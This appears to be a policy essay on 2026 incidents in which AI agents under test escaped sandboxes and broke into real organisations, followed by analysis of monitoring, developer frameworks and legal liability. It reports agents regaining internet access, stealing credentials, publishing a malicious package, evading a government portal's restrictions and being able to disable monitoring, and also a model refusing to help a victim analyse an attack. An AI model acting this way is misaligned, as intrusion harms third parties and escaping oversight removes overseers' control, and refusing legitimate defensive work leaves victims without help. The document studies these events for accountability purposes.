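OpenAI's publication prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three organisations whose systems its models had entered, with the earliest incident in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did.

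In the most serious case, a model reached a database and extracted credentials from a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The database held several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company whose credentials the model then took and used. The registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

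Much less is public about the Meta incident. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident and blamed a setup error by Irregular. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that Meta has not named the company or explained what the model changed. It also covers a Google test in May, again with Irregular as the partner, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies.

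| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | Meta and one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known warning | Late May | None reported before the review | Not public |
| Harm | 11–13 July | From April onwards | Not public |
| Detection | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 23–24 July | Not public |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in old records | Not public |
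| Notice to victims | 20 July | 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July | Not public |
| Repair | First attempt 5–6 July, which failed; wider changes continuing on 26 August | Tests stopped 23 July; restarted with new controls by 31 August | Not public |

Irregular also ran a test in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August. One supplier was therefore involved in incidents at all four developers. In Calabresi's terms, Irregular looks like a cheap cost avoider, because checking that its sandboxes had no internet connection would have protected the public from several companies' models at once. Each developer could have run the same check on its own tests, and Anthropic accepts that it should treat the repairs as its own responsibility.

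### Could anyone have contained the harm?

A developer can rely on monitoring only if it can detect a problem and respond before the harm is done. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents regained access. Hugging Face was much faster, cutting the agents off within about two days of their entering production, but by then they had copied code and data.

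However, counting from July makes OpenAI's record look better than it was. The break-in came 46 days after the first unauthorised internet access, and a team inside the company saw the problem near the start of that period. But the response hardly began, because the people who saw the signs and the people who could stop the tests understood those signs differently. On 27 June, with two weeks left, responders understood that agents were using an improvised message board, and they let the run continue. The containment rule will mean little unless detection time is counted until someone with the authority to stop the system understands why it needs stopping.

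OpenAI says it already had a suitable safeguard, an automated monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used the monitor on many of its large training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With that much warning and a response within 30 minutes, OpenAI would have comfortably satisfied the rule.

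That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident, so they should do well on it. An alert is also useful only if people act on it, which they did not do in June. Even so, the company had built this safeguard and knew how to run it, but had not extended it to the place where the models had the fewest other restraints. This fits the judgement in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

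Anthropic's gap was longer, though the damage was smaller. The April incident went undiscovered for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on the day in April it happened. The malicious package did its damage within an hour, so even a daily review would have come too late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a filter better suited to that kind of harm, which recognises an attempt to leave the sandbox and blocks it before the action takes place. Nobody outside Meta can apply the rule to Meta's case without dates.

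The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an incident that summer, during a test that began on 25 July. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is still slow when agents act in minutes, but it suggests that testing dangerous models doesn't have to involve a months-long gap like Anthropic's.

### Who paid

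Hugging Face paid for its own defence, although the intrusion resulted from another developer's lapse. It had to find the intruders, shut them out and work out what they had taken, and it has published no figure for the cost. KPCW's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* reports that the company first asked Anthropic's Claude models for help, but they refused because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The refusal made the cleanup harder, and Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

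OpenAI helped Hugging Face in kind, working with it on the investigation and admitting it to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's cybersecurity capabilities. Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's July account mentions any payment to a victim, though private settlements are possible. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic says it is helping to repair the damage at the two organisations it reached, but does not say who is paying. It is not known how much the company that Meta's model entered spent on repairs, or whether Meta reimbursed it.

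The smaller victims more closely resemble the flight-data firm, in that they had no connection to AI testing and little means of finding out who had caused their trouble. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), an administrator was already cleaning up in June. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode in September, a day after outside researchers had described it. Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, list other sites where investigators found traces of the agents, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008 and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software.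 The burden on sites like these is mostly the unpaid time of the people who run them.

Taxpayers also bore some of the cost. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The authorities heard about it in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and it expects to send more notices. A notice does not prove a break-in, because OpenAI also sends one when it cannot tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) adds that Hugging Face remains the most severe case OpenAI has found.

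The developers' costs are easier to see. OpenAI's search through its records costs more than $500,000 a day, TechSpot reports, and the company expects it to last months. OpenAI also paused some training, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. The agents also damaged OpenAI by reading 956 secrets stored on its internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR paid for its own staff time but received about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for running experiments.

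These sums complicate the claim that outsiders bear most of the loss. OpenAI may well have spent more money on the Hugging Face incident and its aftermath than Hugging Face did, although nobody can check this without Hugging Face's figures. But OpenAI spent it mainly on investigating its agents and strengthening its own systems, which may prevent future harm but does not compensate past victims. It also spent the money after the harm had occurred, and much of it after the harm had become public. A developer that expects to bear such costs only if somebody finds out has less reason to prevent incidents like the one on the wiki, which OpenAI did not disclose for weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

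### What developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that ties stronger safeguards to greater model capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field must have sufficient safeguards before release. Only a model with "critical" capability must also have them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before general release once a model reaches a critical capability level, and a September 2025 revision extended this to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's revised policy requires a delay until the company can argue that the catastrophic risk is contained.

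Frameworks built mainly around releases and deployments fit the 2026 incidents poorly, because the models did their damage during tests. Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem was a lack of attention as much as a lack of money. In early April, it began a company-wide security drive and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic later said that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The earliest of its three incidents happened that same month.

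All three frameworks also include exceptions tied to competitors. Anthropic may stop waiting when its lead runs out. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. These clauses allow the least careful developer to loosen everyone else's commitments, and the people who would bear the extra risk have no say.

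OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software, is an even looser promise. It lets OpenAI "change or deviate from this policy" and gives outsiders no rights, so a software maker that OpenAI failed to warn could not rely on it to demand better treatment.

Regular publication provides a weaker check. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, in a classifier that screens for dangerous material. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) connects the gap with a changed assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Without the report, outsiders might never have heard of the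 gap. But it lasted longer than the longest interval between reports, so the regular schedule did not ensure that anyone would find it promptly.

The newest commitments deal more directly with testing. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved at Hugging Face, use tools in training or evaluations. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. Anthropic has asked outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and watch the run in real time. It says it follows the same practices. These commitments are clearer than a general promise to keep safeguards adequate, but the companies made them after the break-ins, and each can still rewrite its own.

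A pause protects third parties only if the developer uses it to close gaps that would otherwise have stayed open. The same test applies to the training delay that WPXI reported Anthropic announced in November. Earlier pauses had mixed results. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the practice tasks it uses in training for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and restored those only after fixing them, though it concedes that some flawed tasks still slip through. OpenAI halted its cybersecurity tests for about two days in early July and blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about, but its agents were back online a day after it resumed.

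## What victims can claim under existing law

Hugging Face's chief executive responded to the break-in by asking OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power, rather than by suing. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported them. A victim that sued would rely mainly on negligence and product liability. Both belong to tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them even without a contract between them. In the United States, judges in each state have developed most of these rules case by case, so the same claim may succeed in one state and fail in another.

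### A negligence claim, step by step

A claimant in negligence has to show that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not. Suppose the flight-data firm manages to trace the agent that flooded its service and sues the agent's developer.

Duty is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) says some courts might still find that a developer owed no duty to a distant victim whom nobody could have foreseen at release.

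To prove breach, the firm must show that the developer did less than a reasonably prudent developer would have done. Not knowing about a common technique does not excuse the developer, and neither does following industry practice if the whole industry is too lax. But the law does not expect a developer to adopt new research that few people use yet. A technically outdated safeguard therefore becomes legally outdated only later, once better methods are well established. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that its reasoning monitor was still experimental in July 2026, because it was already using the monitor on many other training runs.

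Choi thinks a more lenient standard may suit AI better. Courts judge doctors by the customs of their profession, and a doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought has taken enough care. Applying this standard to AI developers would leave room for competing approaches while the field is young, and developers would have to testify in court about their customs. It would also weaken complaints about late safeguards, because a delay common to all developers would count as customary.

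To prove causation, the firm must show that it would have escaped harm if the developer had been careful, and that the harm was a foreseeable kind of result. On the first point, the developer may reply that the missing safeguard would have made no difference. On the second, it has a fairly good defence if someone else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. Blaming the model's own unpredictability is a much weaker defence, since Choi notes that only the general nature of the harm has to be foreseeable. California has gone further. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a 2025 state law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

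The flight-data firm would probably lose at the last step, because it has lost customers but its servers still work and its data is intact. Courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage, along with lost wages or medical bills that follow from an injury. They often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits, partly because one accident can cause such losses for an unlimited number of people. A minority of courts would let the firm recover if they could limit the class of victims. Data-breach cases have also become an exception to the rule, but this would help a victim like Hugging Face more than the flight-data firm.

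Many victims would never get to court. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). *P* includes only the part of the probability that the precaution would have removed. Jurors rarely see the formula, but lawyers and economists often use it to explain what "reasonable" means.

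In the flight-data example, a ceiling on requests costs the developer $20,000 a year and prevents $90,000 of expected harm. A developer that leaves it out is therefore negligent and, if the loss is one that courts compensate, owes the full $1 million when the accident happens. A sensible developer will expect this and build the ceiling.

Even with the ceiling, a 1 per cent chance of an accident remains. If an engineer watching the traffic could reduce that to 0.1 per cent for $30,000 a year, this would prevent only $9,000 of expected harm, so the formula would not require hiring one. Without the engineer, society spends the right amount on prevention, which is what Posner wanted from accident law. But if the accident happens, the developer has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so the data firm bears the whole $1 million loss.

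The gap is more serious when nobody knows of a precaution that works. The formula then has no *B*, and the victim bears the loss however large it is. The victims in Weil's phishing example could be in this position. Negligence law also gives a developer little reason to look for a precaution. If the developer spends $50,000 on research and discovers a cheap safeguard, it must install the safeguard or face liability. A developer that never looks avoids the cost of the research and the safeguard, unless a court decides that a prudent developer would have looked.

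In principle, a developer can always take the precaution of waiting. In the earlier example of an early release, waiting cost the developer $600 million and removed $1 billion of expected harm, so releasing at once would fail Hand's test. It would pass if the court also counted the benefits that users would lose by waiting. But courts usually examine particular precautions and seldom ask whether a company should have stayed out of an activity altogether. Jurors also have to estimate the probability of an accident after it has happened, which makes it hard to avoid overestimating.

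### Whether an AI system is a product

Product liability focuses on the product a company sold rather than on how careful its staff were. For AI, the most useful claims are that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger.

Under the design test that many American states use, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. This creates the same gap as in negligence, because a victim who cannot name a precaution cannot name a safer design either. Victims have less to prove under other tests. In California, a product can be defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. However, Choi observes that American courts have moved most of product liability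 back towards asking what was reasonable, although its founders meant it to apply without fault.

A failure-to-warn claim fits users better than third parties. A warning might have led the travel agency to check the agent's settings, but the data firm would never have read it.

Product liability law helps a victim only if the court accepts that software is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question. The most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. Cloud-based AI raises a further doubt because a team keeps changing it, which makes it look more like a service.

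Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, gave a different answer in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had had long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, but she let most of it proceed, including claims that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

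Conway decided only whether the claims could go forward if Garcia's allegations were true. She did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed this one because the parties later settled. The case also concerned a user's death, and courts allow recovery for that more readily than for a stranger's lost business. The decision does support suits against a company further up the supply chain, which matters when a deployer has built its product on someone else's model.

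Later cases have followed a similar path. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that chatbots are now "being treated as products, not speech". Lawyers still add negligence claims, which can continue if a court decides that a chatbot is not a product. Cedric Lacey, whose son Amaurie died in June 2025 after using ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn under both product liability and negligence, according to the Tech Justice Law Project.

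### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

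The directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old law. An AI system released in November 2026 could still come under the new rules if it is later substantially modified, including by an update or its own learning, because it would then count as a new product. National parliaments must also write the directive into their own law, and until they do, a victim generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries, including Spain, had made no known public progress.

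The text deals with outdated safeguards more directly than American law does. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it still controls the product and the defect comes from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". Developers control cloud-based models for as long as they offer them, so a filter that attackers later learn to defeat could make a system defective even if the filter worked well at launch.

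The rule creates no duty to supply updates, only liability if a missing update makes the product defective and someone is harmed. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. An injured person who carelessly failed to install an update may lose some or all of the compensation. The explanatory text before the articles discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but the article itself refers to safety in general. Courts will have to decide whether the rule covers, for example, a chatbot's outdated protections for people in crisis.

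The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but European Union law makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The claimant does not have to explain an AI model's inner workings to qualify for this presumption. The company can rebut each presumption.

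The directive also narrows the gap that the Hand formula leaves, because a product may be defective even if the developer knew about the danger but found it too expensive to fix. Victims usually still bear the loss when nobody could have discovered the danger, since a manufacturer is exempt if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the defect. This exemption will be awkward to apply to AI. Under the explanatory text, manufacturers are responsible when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. A developer may argue that it could not have discovered a particular behaviour, and the victim may reply that everyone knew the model could behave unexpectedly. Member states can remove the exemption, and Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to do without it.

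Almost none of the losses from the 2026 incidents would qualify for compensation under the directive. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for work, purely economic loss and breaches of privacy. That rules out Hugging Face and the flight-data firm. Hobbyists whose websites filled up with agents' posts come closer to qualifying, because the directive covers corruption of private data. But a manufacturer is exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service, and that exemption probably covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test in another country.

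In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped businesses because companies as well as individuals could have used it. It would have set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof in fault-based claims, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims outside the product rules still depend largely on national law.

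### Washington's reliance on the courts

The US administration has chosen existing liability law over new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing law would work better. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new presidential task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It did not specify what would happen to companies that did not comply.

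Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use in this way. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how responsibility is divided between the developer and the user who gave the instructions. Shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

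Courts will be slow to settle which safeguards are enough to avoid liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, which leaves no precedent. Developers replace their models within months. The prospect of a long and expensive case may still make a company more careful, but it gives the company no guidance on which safeguards would be enough.

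In an earlier case, OpenAI argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president rather than the courts, according to a person suing the company who wrote Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. If judges accepted that argument while the administration continued to rely on them to deal with harm from AI, victims would have nowhere to seek redress.

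### The lawsuits over escaped agents

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that the agents did not hack, filed the first suit over the Hugging Face break-in, against OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026. Lotz reports that the suit relies on the state's computer-hacking statute and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, or causing such access, without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

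LASST's first obstacle is showing that it suffered a loss of its own. It claims the staff time it diverted to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The second obstacle is showing knowledge. LASST alleges that the agents knowingly broke in, and that OpenAI's staff caused this with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The published record shows that staff knew in June that agents were using an improvised message board. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Hugging Face before 19 July, so wilful blindness looks like the more promising argument.

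Hugging Face would have a simpler case because the same hacking statute lets a computer's owner sue for the cost of checking what an intruder changed. This avoids the usual difficulty of recovering economic loss, though Hugging Face would also have to prove knowledge.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger suit on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

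California is seeking a court order, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000 per defendant. OpenAI spends more than that in half a day searching its own records. If the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the penalties could be enormous.

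Other plaintiffs want to stop AI development itself. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that outsiders have approved (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026). In November, a group of nonprofits sued five developers to freeze work on advanced AI (Atkins, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, 2026).

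These suits resemble regulation by judges. They could change how developers behave, but their main aim is not to compensate the organisations that the agents broke into.

### Whether lawsuits punish candour

A company that warns about its own technology gives plaintiffs evidence that the harm was foreseeable. VandeHei and Allen write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it. The warnings can also support a claim for punitive damages, which depend on whether a company knew of a danger and sold the product anyway.

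Plaintiffs are already using this evidence. California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint also notes OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The nonprofits' suit relies on predictions of catastrophe by the developers' own executives.

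Staying silent about a risk would give a company only limited protection, because foreseeability depends on warnings from outside experts as well as on what the company has admitted. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical model that writes a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. After that publication, a developer would struggle to claim that nobody could have imagined an escape from a test environment. The European exemption for undiscoverable defects likewise depends on the best knowledge available to anyone, not on what the manufacturer knew.

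Candour can also help the defence. VandeHei and Allen expect developers' lawyers to argue that the companies spoke openly about dangers and worked hard to reduce them. That argument helps a company that added a safeguard after its warning, but hurts one that did nothing. American evidence rules also generally prevent a victim from using a repair that a company made after an accident to prove that it was careless before, though they usually do not protect a report about what went wrong.

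Companies also face legal risks if they conceal information. In a single complaint, Bonta quotes OpenAI's published reports and accuses the company of a lack of transparency. A European court will presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence.

The objection is more convincing when it concerns internal records. A court can order a company to hand over its private files, so a public warning often adds little to what the other side would have found anyway. A company that fears lawsuits is safest if it doesn't write dangers down, or doesn't look for them. Its engineers would then lack records that would help them close gaps, such as Wallich and Douglas's debt cards.

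A developer that discloses its risks may also look worse to a jury than a rival that took the same risks and kept quiet. Requiring every developer to keep and publish the same records would remove most of that disadvantage. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure is a step toward this, but nobody has specified the penalty for refusing, so a company can weigh the definite risk of lawsuits from disclosing against an unknown penalty.

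## Contracts and liability shields that move risk away from developers

A developer that loses in court may still be able to make a customer pay the damages if their contract says so. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest makers of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a template for state legislation, describes such contracts as routine. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, but software companies have used similar terms for decades.

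### What a deployer could recover

Contracts move risk away from developers mainly through four kinds of clause. In a disclaimer, the seller declines to promise that the product is accurate or suits the buyer's purpose. A cap limits how much the buyer can claim, often to the fees it paid over the previous year, and usually comes with a clause that excludes lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, including what that party owes to outsiders. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Consumer terms often ban class actions as well, which leaves people with small losses little reason to claim. Arbitrators' decisions set no precedent, so arbitration clauses also make courts slower to work out which safeguards are enough.

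Suppose the deployer in the flight-data example pays the developer $100,000 a year under a contract with all four clauses. This time a fault in the model causes the agent to damage the data firm's servers, a loss that courts readily compensate. The data firm sues the deployer and wins $1 million. Some of the deployer's customers then leave, costing it another $500,000 in profit.

The deployer has lost $1.5 million. It cannot claim the lost profit, and the cap cuts the rest of its claim from $1 million to $100,000. It therefore recovers less than 7 per cent of its loss, and only if it can get around the disclaimer. If the data firm sues the developer instead and wins, the developer pays the $1 million and then recovers it from the deployer under the indemnity.

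In Tsoy's model, a deployer that takes on more risk can bargain for a lower fee, but a small company that accepts standard terms online cannot. Shifting risk to the deployer makes sense when the deployer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It is harder to defend when the fault lies in a model that the deployer cannot inspect or repair.

The Future of Life Institute's template would void business-to-business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. Each company, including a careless deployer, would remain liable for its own contribution to the harm. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), would void only terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. Courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable.

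These clauses don't bind the data firm, because a contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. The firm can ignore the cap and the arbitration clause and sue the developer for its full loss. This matters most when the deployer is short of money. If the developer pays the data firm $1 million and the deployer has only $300,000, the developer can recover at most $300,000 from the deployer and bears the other $700,000. If the court holds only the deployer liable, the data firm bears that $700,000 loss instead.

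### The moral crumple zone

Blame can pass further down, to the employee who was supposed to watch the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator can protect the technology and its makers by absorbing blame.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

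The driver was plainly inattentive, but Htin argues that the job made this likely, because people who passively watch a reliable system tend to stop concentrating. People also trust machines too much. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot that had malfunctioned earlier.

The crash is better evidence that blame can shift to an employee than that financial liability can. The company paid the family's settlement, which a safety driver could hardly have afforded. The greater danger is that a company feels less pressure to fix its software or redesign the job once the public blames a distracted employee.

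A contract that makes the customer responsible for checking an AI system's output can create the same kind of job. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see. The doctors cannot verify its findings, so under Hand's formula the burden of checking is practically infinite and failing to check is not negligent, but they may be blamed anyway. Htin would make the deployer liable for putting people in that position without suitable tools and training. If the AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer had been negligent unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard.

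### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

Unlike a contract, a statute can take away a third party's right to sue. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham filed on 4 February 2026, would have done this for some of the worst accidents an AI system could cause. Cutinello, who covered a hearing on the bill, reported that it was an initiative of OpenAI.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, counts as a developer. PPC Land (2026) reports that this would probably include OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The bill does not protect deployers, so victims who could no longer sue the developer would sue the deployer instead.

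The bill counts a harm as critical only if at least 100 people die or are seriously injured, or property damage reaches $1 billion. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists the weapon as a separate kind of critical harm, but under the bill's wording the casualty or damage threshold applies to weapons too.

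These definitions have odd results. A careless developer could owe $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million in damage, but nothing for one that caused $1.1 billion. The developer would have no shield if a criminal directed its model step by step through a deadly attack on a power grid, but could have one if its AI agent carried out the same attack unprompted. California stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, but under these definitions autonomy would be one way to qualify for protection.

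To be shielded from liability under the bill, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means ignoring a known serious risk, so a victim could no longer win by proving ordinary carelessness. The developer must also have published a safety protocol and, on release, a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. The protocol must describe the developer's testing, danger thresholds, security and monitoring, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer must state "whether and how" it uses outside assessors, and could presumably answer that it uses none. It may also redact trade secrets and proprietary information.

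The timing requirement is the weakest part of the bill. To qualify for the shield, a developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model". Read literally, this means a company could abandon its promised monitoring the day after release and keep the shield, as long as doing so was not reckless. The bill would therefore do little about safeguards that become outdated.

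A developer does not have to publish either document if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated. This spares companies paperwork for small updates, but it also covers cases where a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, which Anthropic has told investors can happen.

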